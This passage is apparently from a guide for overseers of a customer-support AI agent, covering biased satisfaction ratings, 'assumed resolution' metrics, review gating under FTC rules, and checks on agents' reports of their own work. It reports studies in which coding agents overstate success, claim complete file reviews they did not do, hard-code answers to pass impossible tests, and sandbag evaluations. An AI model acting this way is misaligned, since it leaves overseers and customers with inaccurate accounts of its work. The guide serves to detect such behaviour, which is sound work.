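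The weighted estimate is less precise than one from a random sample of the same size. With 1,550 answers from a random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points either way. After weighting it is about 3.5, because so much depends on 150 people. The margin grows much larger as the invitation probabilities become more extreme. If the agent invited only 2% of dissatisfied customers, the shop would expect 15 bad ratings, each counting 50 times. By chance, it could easily get 10 instead, which would put the weighted score at 78%, or 20, which would put it at 64%.

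### Where the weights fail

The correction works only if every customer had some chance of being invited. Suppose the agent never invites 1,000 of the dissatisfied customers, perhaps because it closed their conversations as "abandoned". Weighting can't account for them, because none of them is in the file. The shop would get 1,400 good ratings and 100 bad ones, and the weighted score would be 77.8%. That score is correct for the 9,000 customers the agent might have invited, but the shop could easily mistake it for the score for all 10,000.

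Another problem is that nobody recorded each customer's probability of being asked. A log of who was asked is not enough. If the shop knows only that the agent invited 6,200 of 10,000 customers and gives everyone a probability of 62%, all the weights are equal and the score stays at 90.3%. An analyst could estimate the probabilities from details in the log, such as refund amount, conversation length and closing tag, but this works only if those details capture everything that affected both the agent's choice and the customer's satisfaction. The method would fail if the agent reacted to the wording of a customer's last message, or to a payment error missing from the log.

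Some agents have no useful probability to record. If an agent follows a fixed rule, such as asking whenever the customer says thank you, its probability of asking is either one or zero in each conversation. Asking the agent afterwards how likely it was to send a request would only produce another self-report. To produce a usable probability, ordinary software has to choose at random whether to send each request and log the probability it used.

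Even if the shop keeps perfect records of its invitations, the weighted score can still be biased, because customers choose whether to answer. Suppose 25% of invited satisfied customers answer, but only 10% of dissatisfied ones, who may have given up on the shop. The shop then gets 60 bad ratings instead of 150, and the weighted score is 85.4%. If half of the dissatisfied customers answer because they are angry, the weighted score is 53.8%. The bias formula still holds if $\pi$ stands for the chance of an invitation multiplied by the chance of an answer. But the shop controls only the chance of an invitation, and it can't work out the chance of an answer from the ratings alone.

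### What the answers establish without assumptions

The shop can see how much its estimate depends on the assumptions by dropping them all. It has 1,550 answers and knows nothing about the other 8,450 customers. If all of those were dissatisfied, 1,400 of the 10,000 customers would be satisfied, or 14%. If all of them were satisfied, the figure would be 9,850, or 98.5%. These are the worst-case bounds, and the ratings alone are consistent with any figure between them.

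The range is 84.5 points wide because 84.5% of customers gave no answer. More conversations would narrow it only if a larger share of customers answered. To get the range down to ten points, the shop would need answers from 90% of them. The usual margin of error around the 90.3% is about 1.5 points because it covers only chance variation among people who answer.

Even bounds this wide show an overseer where to look for more information, and one fact from outside the survey can tighten them a lot. The payment provider's ledger shows 2,000 promised refunds that never arrived. If the shop assumes that none of those customers is satisfied a week later, the upper bound falls from 98.5% to just under 80%. The reported 90.3% is then impossible, and the shop can reject it without sending another survey.

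### Who volunteers feedback

Many AI products don't send users requests for ratings, and just put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The logs held about 36,000 turns of chat in 6,300 conversations. Developers had rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%, in about 2% of the conversations. With so few ratings, worst-case bounds on the share of good answers would be more than 99 percentage points wide.

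The researchers looked for feedback in the developers' own messages instead. They used a language model to classify the tone of each message that followed an answer, on the theory that a message like "this doesn't work" amounts to a rating. They then removed pasted error logs from messages that looked negative, because the classifier tended to mistake the logs for anger. About 8% of turns had a positive or negative tone, more than 13 times the share with a rating. Seven in eight of the turns in that 8% were negative.

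This doesn't mean the assistant was mostly bad. Nam and colleagues suggest that one reason for the imbalance is that a developer who needs a correction has to write another message, while a satisfied one can get on with the work. Their method can't score conversations with only one message, which made up a third of the total. It also leaves out anyone who made ten or fewer requests, such as someone who tried the assistant twice and gave up. The classifier agreed with human labels on 75% of a sample of messages, and did better on negative messages (85%) than on positive ones (69%). The messages lean towards complaints, but averaging them with feedback from selectively invited users, which leans towards praise, wouldn't produce a fair score.

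Invitations change which people answer as well as how many. In the travel-site experiment by Brandes and colleagues, fewer than 1% of customers who had not yet received an email wrote a review on the first day after their trip. Over the whole study, with repeated emails, customers reviewed 18.6% of bookings. Customers who had received the first email left a smaller share of extreme reviews, at both ends of the scale. Among poor and middling reviews from that first day, 28% were poor without the email and 19% with it. Among top and middling reviews, 54% were top without the email and 50% with it.

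Those two changes roughly cancelled out, so in most comparisons the average rating stayed the same. An overseer who watched only the average would have seen no sign that a different set of people was now answering.

In their model, a customer who hasn't yet written a review either posts one on a given day, loses interest, or stays a potential reviewer. Suppose that each day 1% post, and that 5% of those with strong opinions lose interest, compared with 20% of those with middling opinions. After a week, about 65% of the customers with strong opinions are still potential reviewers, compared with about 20% of those with middling opinions. An email brings back people who had lost interest, most of whom have middling opinions. The experiment's results fit this explanation, though Brandes and colleagues don't rule out that people also get more satisfaction from sharing strong opinions.

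This makes matters worse for a shop whose agent chooses which customers to email. Emailing everyone would also draw responses from the mildly pleased and the mildly annoyed. If the agent emails only customers who seem pleased, the shop hears from dissatisfied customers only when they are angry enough to write unprompted.

### Silence counted as a solved case

Vendors of support agents get around low response rates by treating a missing response as a positive one. Intercom calls a case an assumed resolution when the customer leaves without asking for more help, and a confirmed resolution when the customer indicates that the last answer was satisfactory. Under an older version of the policy, Intercom called assumed resolutions "soft resolutions" and gave customers 24 hours to come back before it applied the label. SparrowDesk, a smaller vendor, also waits 24 hours, then counts and bills a conversation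 as resolved if the customer left after the agent's final reply and hasn't written since.

Suppose that in the shop's 10,000 refund conversations, 2,000 of the satisfied customers confirm that the agent helped and the other 5,000 leave without saying anything. Of the 3,000 dissatisfied customers, 1,000 ask for more help and 2,000 leave without saying anything because they believe a refund is coming. The dashboard shows 2,000 confirmed and 7,000 assumed resolutions, a resolution rate of 90%, but in 2,000 of those cases the customer never gets the refund.

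This metric is the most favourable end of the range given by the worst-case bounds. If the shop treated missing ratings the same way, it would report 98.5% satisfaction. A label can hide the assumption entirely. Stripe, whose software handles Fin's billing, says Intercom bills customers "for resolved issues only", but the same passage counts people who don't ask for more help among the resolved issues.

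*Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026), a post by a business on Intercom's user forum, reports a wide gap between confirmed and assumed resolutions. It complains that many of the assumed ones were not resolved, usually where the question was complex or personal. This is one business's impression, with no count to support it. But silence is probably least informative for complex and personal questions, because the customer can't easily tell whether the answer is right.

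Confirmation is better evidence, but it has the timing problem from the previous section. SparrowDesk's examples of a confirming message include "Thank you", which most people would write after hearing that their refund is on its way.

Vendors limit when silence counts as success, but these limits leave gaps. Intercom deducts a resolution only when the customer returns to the same conversation, so the resolution may still count if the customer phones the shop or disputes the payment with their bank instead. Intercom also counts silence as a success after an answer but not after a clarifying question, so the agent can affect the result through its choice of last message.

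Zendesk's earlier AI check tested whether the bot's response was relevant, but a relevant reply can still leave the problem unsolved. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* now separates "contained" from "verified" resolutions. An overseer should ask any vendor for a similar split, because a single resolution rate doesn't show how many resolutions were counted only because the user stopped replying.

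### Steering pleased customers to a review page

In review gating, a business first asks all its customers privately how things went, then invites only the pleased ones to post on a public review page. An agent could do this without a survey by offering the review link only to customers who sound happy.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) include almost exactly this case. A marketer asks recent buyers for feedback, invites those who are very positive to post reviews on other websites, and only thanks the rest. According to the Guides, this may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the posted reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise be. A marketer is allowed to invite every recent buyer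 to post a review, even if the invitation expresses a hope for good reviews.

The Consumer Review Rule, which took effect in October 2024, is more specific and carries stronger penalties. Among other things, it bans fake reviews, payment for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, and undisclosed reviews by insiders. A court can impose up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to companies suspected of breaking the rule. These penalties apply only to knowing violations.

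The provision closest to gating covers suppression. It bars a business from misrepresenting the reviews on its site as most or all of those submitted while hiding some because of their low ratings or negative sentiment. The FTC (2024) justified it partly by an investigation of Yotpo, a review-management company. More than 4,500 of its merchant clients were automatically publishing only four- and five-star reviews.

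The provision applies to reviews that have been "submitted". If an agent never sends the review link to an unhappy customer, that customer may never submit a review, so the business has no review to hide. According to the FTC's staff, the rule doesn't specifically prohibit asking only customers whom a business thinks are happy, but the practice could violate the FTC Act. The same applies to offering a reward to customers whom the business expects to be positive, as long as the reward doesn't depend on what they write.

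NADA, the US car dealers' association, gives its members a stricter warning. The rule exempts "generalized solicitations" from some of its provisions, and NADA says a request sent only to happy customers wouldn't qualify and could be a violation. NADA is right that the request wouldn't qualify, but that matters only where those provisions apply. They cover reviews that a business buys or gets from insiders and that misrepresent the reviewer's experience. They don't cover honest praise from a real customer, so the staff's answer seems the better reading. A dealer who follows NADA's advice will still be safer, because the general ban still applies.

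Most of the ratings in this section fall outside the rule, because it defines a consumer review as one published on a website or platform that displays such reviews, and the shop's head of support reads the agent's ratings in private. If the vendor advertised the 90.3%, the general ban could apply, since under the Guides a published customer poll counts as a claim about what ordinary consumers can expect. It is more practical for the head of support to require a fair sample in the contract with the vendor.

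### Checks an overseer can run

The easiest check needs no new survey. The shop compares invitation rates between customers who differ on a fact the agent doesn't record, such as whether their refund arrived. In the example, the agent invited 20% of the 2,000 customers whose promised refunds failed and 72.5% of everyone else. Whatever the cause, a gap that large shows that the ratings can't represent all customers.

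Repeat contacts reveal more, because they cover people who never received a request. The shop counts how many invited and uninvited customers come back about the same order within, say, two weeks. If 5% of satisfied customers and 40% of dissatisfied ones come back, the rate is 8% among invited customers and 27% among uninvited ones. The shop should match contacts by order number, so that a customer who opens a new chat isn't counted as a new case, and should include phone calls and emails.

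The shop can use the same data to make a rough estimate of the true score. Of the people who gave a good rating, 5% returned, compared with 40% of those who gave a bad one. Among all 10,000 customers, 15.5% returned. If $d$ is the dissatisfied share, then 0.05 + 0.35$d$ = 0.155, so $d$ is 30% and satisfaction is 70%. With only 150 bad ratings, the 40% has a margin of error of about eight points, which alone means satisfaction could be anywhere from 61% to 76%. Even the top of that range is well below 90.3%. The estimate assumes that people who gave no rating return as often as equally satisfied people who did, which might not hold if, for example, the least happy customers have given up on the shop.

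A difference in repeat contacts can have innocent causes. If the agent doesn't send surveys after handing a case to a person, and those cases are harder, uninvited customers will contact the shop again more often. The shop should therefore compare customers whose cases are similar, such as those that involved the same type of refund and ended the same way. It should also check other evidence, such as disputed charges, because customers who give up don't come back to complain.

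For resolution rates, the shop should ask for confirmed and assumed cases separately, then check the assumed ones. It can check all 7,000 silent customers against its ledger and would find the 2,000 missing payments. A business without such a record could have someone pick 200 silent cases at random and find out what happened in each. If 57 turned out to be unresolved, the estimated unresolved rate among silent cases would be 28.5%, give or take about six points. Some software may help with this check. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a request on Intercom's forum for a measure of how often customers come back after an apparent resolution, is now labeled "Released".

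Customers write messages whether or not they are invited, so the shop could also compare the two groups by classifying the tone of their messages, as Nam and colleagues did with developers. It could classify only the customers' words so that the agent's cheerful replies don't affect the result. With a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time, the percentages themselves mean little, but a large difference between the groups would still be informative. The comparison would miss customers who are polite because they don't yet know that their refund has failed.

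Finally, for any score, the overseer should ask how many conversations there were (10,000 for the shop), how many the agent could have surveyed (also 10,000), how many customers it invited (6,200) and how many answered (1,550). If the vendor can supply only the number who answered, the overseer can't calculate even the worst-case bounds.

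## Checking the agent's reports of its own work

The head of support couldn't use customer ratings to check the agent's monthly summary, even if the sample were fair. Suppose the agent reports that all 9,000 promised refunds have been paid. Each customer knows about at most one refund, so someone has to compare the agent's figure with the payment provider's ledger, which lists 7,000 payments.

### From a report to a list of claims

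A checker splits a work report into claims that a record could confirm or refute, finds the record relevant to each one, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or beyond the record. Yang and colleagues, who applied similar rules to coding agents, count a claim as supported only if the record matches its scope, its conditions and the state it describes. A claim is contradicted, and counts as an overclaim, if an applicable record shows something else. A claim is beyond the record if the record exists but establishes less than the claim asserts.

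| Claim in the shop's summary | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent told 9,000 customers that a refund was coming | The chat platform holds 9,000 such messages | Supported |
| All 9,000 refunds have been paid | The ledger shows 7,000 payments | Contradicted |
| The bank caused the delays | The payment system logged 2,000 errors, with no cause | Beyond the record |

If a summary put all three claims in one sentence, a checker who gave that sentence a single verdict would lose most of the information.

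The checker can also be unfair to the agent. A claim might be true even if its record is missing, so Yang and colleagues left such claims unresolved and didn't treat a missing test alone as evidence against the agent. The agent may also have admitted the problem elsewhere in the report. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a pilot in which a small model worked on coding tasks that no correct solution could pass. Judged by its actions alone, the model had falsely reported success in nine runs, but in all nine it had openly reported editing the contradictory test.

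Claims of success deserve the most attention. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports contained unsupported claims, and in all nine the agent said the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the records.

A checker who starts from the report's claims will miss whatever the agent left out. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) therefore calls for a set of records fixed in advance, so that omissions show up as gaps. For the shop, this could be the chat platform's list of all 10,000 conversation numbers. The agent's own plan could also serve as a list. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares plans, reports and action logs by translating them into the same six types of action. But the agent also writes the plan, so if it leaves work out of the plan, this comparison might not reveal that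 the work was never done.

### A healthy service running the old version

One case from Yang and colleagues shows why the wording of a claim matters. A coding agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported that production, the version that real users see, was "deployed and healthy". The deployment record did contain a healthy result, but it was for an older version of the code.

| Claim in the report | What the record showed at the time | Verdict |
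|---|---|---|
| The live service is healthy | A healthy result for the live service | Supported |
| The fix is running in the live service | A healthy result that named an older version | Beyond the record |

Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started, so the second verdict changes to "contradicted". A later check can change a verdict only if it concerns the same version and nothing relevant changed between the report and the check. If the new build had started and then crashed, finding the old process running an hour later would prove little about what was running when the agent made its report.

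The evidence was all genuine. The agent had written and uploaded a real fix, and the service was healthy. A reader who matched the word "healthy" in the report to the same word in the log would have approved the claim, and only comparing the version numbers would have exposed the error. The support agent could make a similar mistake by citing a genuine $40 payment to a customer as proof of this month's refund when the payment was for an earlier order.

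### How often coding agents' reports fail the check

Yang and colleagues took their reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They randomly selected 500 sessions and took at most one report from each, which gave them 435 reports about work the agent had done. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one contradicted or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of those, 100 contained more than one, so finding one is a good reason to check the rest of the report closely.

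The true share could be higher, because the researchers counted a report as unaffected if its only doubtful claims were ones they couldn't resolve. The developers had also chosen to log their sessions publicly, and the results may differ for most companies' private code. The figure is at best a reason to check a support agent's reports of its own work.

To find out what kinds of errors agents make, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them.

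| Kind of error | Claims | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository | Which required result does the record establish, and under which conditions? |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten | What number, action or test result does the record contain? |
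| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it as the cause | What evidence rules out other causes? |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent placed a fix in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed | Does the evidence belong to this item and this version? |

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because some claims contained two kinds of error. They cover only errors that a user noticed. Overstated success may be so common partly because users discover it as soon as they try the product, whereas few would check an explanation of why something broke.

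Checking every claim by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives the language model GPT-6 Astra the report, the earlier records and a checklist based on these kinds of error. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, it caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful (its precision). The same model, given only a request to find unfaithful claims, had a recall of 59.71% and a precision of 78.75%.

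The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. The detector caught about 420 of them, missed about 60 and raised about 40 false alarms. Some false alarms occurred because the detector was too strict. In one, an agent reported that installing a package had created a file. The human annotators accepted this because the file had been absent before and the installation had succeeded, but the detector flagged it because nobody had checked the folder afterwards.

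The detector's precision would fall if unfaithful claims were rarer. Suppose 100 of 2,000 claims in a business's reports were unfaithful. With the same error rates, the detector would catch 87 of them and wrongly flag about 43 of the 1,900 faithful claims, so a third of its alarms would be false. The detector would still be useful if a person reviewed its alarms, but it would be too unreliable for automatic penalties.

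### Reviews that skipped files

The SWE-chat reports came from many kinds of work, so it is hard to tell how much each agent had left undone. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) made this measurable with OverclaimBench, a test consisting of five reviews of 100 to 519 files each: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payment service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next period of work. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files and asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

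The researchers tested twelve models 20 times on each of five reviews. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the reviews, which left 1,140 runs. To find out which files an agent had read, the researchers identified lines of text that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as touched if the agent's tools had returned at least one such line. This standard is generous, since reading one line of a 100-line file could count. All the files in a review would have fit in each proprietary model's context window.

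Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. For each of these runs, a language model read the agent's final message and saved report alongside the list of untouched files, then judged whether the agent had disclosed leaving files untouched. It judged each run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of them.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of planted defects missed |
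|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files out but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two rows misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, and the share varies by model from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were misleading even though every sentence was true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them.

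Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects 58.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The misses came mainly from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where defects were hard to find. But their users knew that part of the work remained, while users who believed the review was complete had no reason to look again.

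An agent that truthfully reports reading every file may still have reviewed them carelessly. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single defective proof. In some of the reports approving it, the model restated the faulty step in corrected form, as though the file had contained the standard argument, and claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Counting the opened files can't reveal this error, so the checker has to compare the reported contents with the file.

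The researchers also tested whether agents did better when they had to divide the work among subagents (agents that they start themselves). In 1,200 additional runs with six models, this requirement cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of all reviews that misled fell from 46% to 30.5%, but among incomplete reviews it rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. An overseer who wants fewer misleading reports should therefore prefer that agents divide the work, but should trust an incomplete review even less when subagents did it.

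These percentages depend on the tasks. The researchers made the file sets large and spread out the evidence because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly with Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The study shows that all twelve models would misreport a long, tedious review, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary work.

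### Shortcuts admitted on request

Ghosh's main experiments produced much more honest reports. Each coding task gave the agent a description of a function and a set of tests to pass. In some versions, one test required a wrong answer, and in others two tests contradicted each other. A correct solution would fail, so any pass showed that the agent had cheated. The agent worked inside an isolated container, while a computer outside it reran the tests and kept a signed record of every tool call.

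Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed five of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed two of 120. Another nine passes came from runs whose instructions said that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, for a total of 55. In all 55, the agent had written code that treated the faulty test's input as a special case.

After each task, Ghosh asked the same model for a final report to the user, covering "what you changed, why, and anything they should know". The model mentioned the special case in all 55 reports. In one, it acknowledged that the code gave a fixed answer for one input even though the agent's own calculation had produced the opposite answer. A person checked all the labels.

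Without that request, Sonnet and Opus didn't mention the special case in any of their 52 cheating runs, and Haiku mentioned it in two of three. This silence is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it may seem, because a run ended as soon as the agent's submission passed, and Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no text for the user along the way. They left the user uninformed but made no false statement. A business whose agent only marks tasks as done could be just as uninformed, and might learn a lot by requesting a report.

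A language model that judged whether the agent had cheated caught all 55 cases, even when it saw only the final report. Fixed rules applied to the record caught 27, because they looked for particular patterns in the code and missed special cases written in other ways. A few runs also contained temporary changes that appeared in the record of individual actions but not in the final files.

Adding one sentence to the instructions reduced the cheating itself. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times without a notice, eight times when told an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and six times when told a person would review the work. It also cheated six times when told "This session is recorded", and once when told not to treat tests as special cases. Its success on the ordinary versions barely changed. Ghosh also tried the AI-reviewer notice on Haiku, which went from two cheats to one,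 but tested the other three only on Sonnet. The results don't show whether the notices worked because Sonnet expected to be caught or because they reminded it of a norm.

### Why one set of agents confessed and the other didn't

Ghosh's judge could rely on the final report alone, while the reports in OverclaimBench misled the reader in four out of five incomplete reviews. Both sets of agents had been asked about their work. The results are compatible because Ghosh's judge recognised 55 admissions and didn't have to detect any lies. If an agent falsely writes that it has read all 240 proofs, a judge can't tell that the claim is false without the list of opened files.

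That leaves the question of why the agents behaved so differently. The experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Ghosh | Smyth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write one function | Review 100 to 519 files |
| Request for an account | Separate, after the task had ended | Part of the original instructions |
| What honesty required | Describing code the agent had just written | Listing files the agent had never opened |
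| Effect on the finished work | None, since the code had already passed | The review would look incomplete |
| Admissions | 55 of 55 cheating runs | 152 of 774 incomplete runs |

Whether an agent reports its work accurately probably depends a great deal on what it has to admit. Adding a special case is a single, recent action that the agent can find by looking at its own code. To report 85 unopened files, the agent would have to compare a long list of files with everything it had read. Some false claims of completeness may come from never making that comparison, but this is a less plausible excuse for an agent that opened one file out of 240.

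The timing of the question may matter too. Agents in OverclaimBench described their coverage in the same document as their findings, so an admission would have made that document look worse. Ghosh asked after the code had passed, when an admission could no longer affect the result. The wording of Ghosh's question also invited disclosure, and Ghosh warns that an agent might reveal less in a report for a reader it wants to please.

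The models differed as well. Claude Sonnet 5 admitted the gap in 13 of its 75 incomplete reviews, while the newer Sonnet 5.5 admitted all 47 of its cheats. Some of that difference could come from better training. All of Ghosh's agents came from one company, and the tasks were short programming exercises.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, but a business could do so with its own agent. After a random half of the agent's long reviews, the business could ask in a separate message which files the agent had left unopened, then compare the answers with the tool records. If the agent admitted skipping files much more often when asked, the timing and wording of the question would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the business would know not to rely on asking.

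### Rewarding an honest confession separately

Developers can also train a model to give this kind of account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers the user and then writes a confession if a system message requests one. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

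In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. These labels could easily have fooled a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might cheat on the answer but not on the confession. Suppose a hard programming task offers a 10% chance of success by honest work and a 50% chance of fooling the judge by cheating. Cheating then earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But an honest admission can point to the exact line of code that cheats, and a judge might confirm that 90% of the time, so admitting the cheating earns more reward than denying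 it. In general, the method favours honesty if the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial.

OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge for both its answers and its confessions. The answers increasingly fooled the judge, while the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it. That figure is a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of the violations.

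The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to name the misbehaviour and state that it had therefore failed an objective, while the untrained model more often wrote that it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened.

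Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Some models deliberately answer badly in such a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In most of the apparent failures, the model confessed to wrong answers but not to its motive for them. An overseer could have used these confessions to learn that the answers were wrong, but they would have been little help in deciding whether to trust the model again.

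According to OpenAI, when confessions missed a violation, it was usually because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported the problem fixed. The code had silently discarded every instruction, which the agent discovered only after the user complained. An honest confession right after the work would have repeated the error, but checking the database would have exposed it.

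The argument about rewards also applies mainly to admissions. A judge can quickly confirm that a line of code cheats, but a confession that reports no problems is about as hard to check as the work itself. If the judge couldn't see which files an agent had opened, a false claim to have checked everything would probably pass, and training might reinforce it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer questions honestly without raising problems nobody asked about. They suggest also reading the model's written reasoning, and in many of their comparisons, a monitor given this reasoning did better than one given only the confession.

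The method works only if developers keep the rewards separate. In the mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), honest reports on unsolvable tasks prevail only if the reward for them exceeds a threshold. Dishonest reporting below that threshold is a form of learned concealment. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same model that does the normal work and could in theory make it worse at that work. It proposes putting the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model answers.

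It is unclear how much training of this general kind has improved ordinary reports. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier tried a different remedy, training models on tasks they couldn't complete and rewarding them for admitting failure. Three GPT-5.6 models released after that change misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The researchers had no versions of the models without this training for comparison, so it may still have helped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false claims of completed tasks than in previous Claude models. However, the model was more willing than recent ones to assert something it knew to be false when its operator instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. In the shop, the vendor may write the operator's instructions.

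### Requesting a report that someone can check

A business that buys an agent usually can't change its training, but it can specify what a report must contain. Yang and colleagues recommend that any claim of success state the item or version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with, then assured the user that it should start normally. It froze on the user's next attempt. The agent could have reported that the plugin had passed the test with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

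In a good report, the shop's agent might state that it promised 9,000 refunds, that the ledger shows payments for 7,000, and that it hasn't established why the other 2,000 are missing. It should list the order numbers, because a total can't be traced to particular customers. As with the rating requests, the shop's own software should fetch the ledger entries, so the agent can't pick only the payments that went through.

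The shop should request the report after the work has ended. In a later pilot with 40 runs, Ghosh found five in which the agent wrote, before running any tests, that they had passed. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected all five reports before it finished, but a user who read an early draft would have been misinformed. Asking separately what the agent skipped takes little effort, though the shop should treat the answer "nothing" as another claim to check.

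If the shop scores the agent's reports, it should score them separately from the refunds and do more than penalize false statements. If it only penalized false statements, the agent could score well by reporting that "some refunds may not have arrived", which is true but almost useless. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report of the same work. All three should get the same score for the work, and the accurate one should get the best score for reporting.

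The shop can match all 10,000 case notes to the ledger automatically. For the remaining claims, a person should check every one that affects the contract's renewal and a random sample of the rest. If all the claims in a sample of 60 are supported, the share of unsupported claims among the rest is probably below 5%, because a higher share would produce such a sample less than one time in 20. If several are unsupported, the shop should check more claims before anyone relies on the summary.

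## Checking interviews and summaries written by a model

The payment provider's ledger shows how many refunds went through, but no comparable record shows what customers thought of the service. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 refund customers each write a comment of about 40 words. The agent condenses these roughly 120,000 words into a 400-word page for the head of support, or about one word for every 300 that customers wrote.

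| What the comments contain | What the agent writes | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| 600 customers had to chase their refund | "Some customers mentioned delays" | The count |
| Six customers received someone else's home address | Nothing | A rare but serious complaint |
| "They told me three times that they'd paid. They hadn't." | "A few customers had questions about payment status" | The tone |
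| 500 customers blame the agent for promising money that never came | "Payments sometimes failed to arrive" | Who complained about whom |

A checker who looked only for false claims would find none here.

### Changes in tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's summary changes the tone of the original, and in which direction. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, one text at a time. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

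In the product reviews, the commonest shift was from positive to neutral. It occurred in 6.2% to 7.4% of the summaries by three of the models and in 21.2% of those by the fourth, Phi-3-mini. Adding up the shifts in each direction gives this picture for the reviews:

| Model | Summary more positive than the review | Summary more negative than the review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% |
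| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% |

For three models, shifts in the two directions nearly canceled out, while Phi-3-mini mostly toned down praise. In the news interviews, most shifts were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

An overseer still has reason to worry that summaries will soften complaints. Depending on the model, 4.2% to 9.1% of all the review summaries made a negative review sound neutral or positive. If a fifth of the reviews were negative, even the lower figure would mean that about one in five negative reviews was softened this way.

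Summaries also tended to match the start of a text better than the rest. Between 5.4% and 7.6% of the review summaries matched the opening third clearly more closely than the middle. If a customer begins with "Thanks for the quick reply" and then describes a missing refund, the summary could underplay the refund. As a remedy, Alessa and colleagues highlight summarising each third of the text separately, with equal space for each.

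The models in this study are small or old, and some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors by GPT-4o-mini. None of the models was summarising comments about itself. The results are a good reason not to assume which direction the changes will go, but the shop has to measure the changes its own agent makes.

### Fair coverage of praise and complaints

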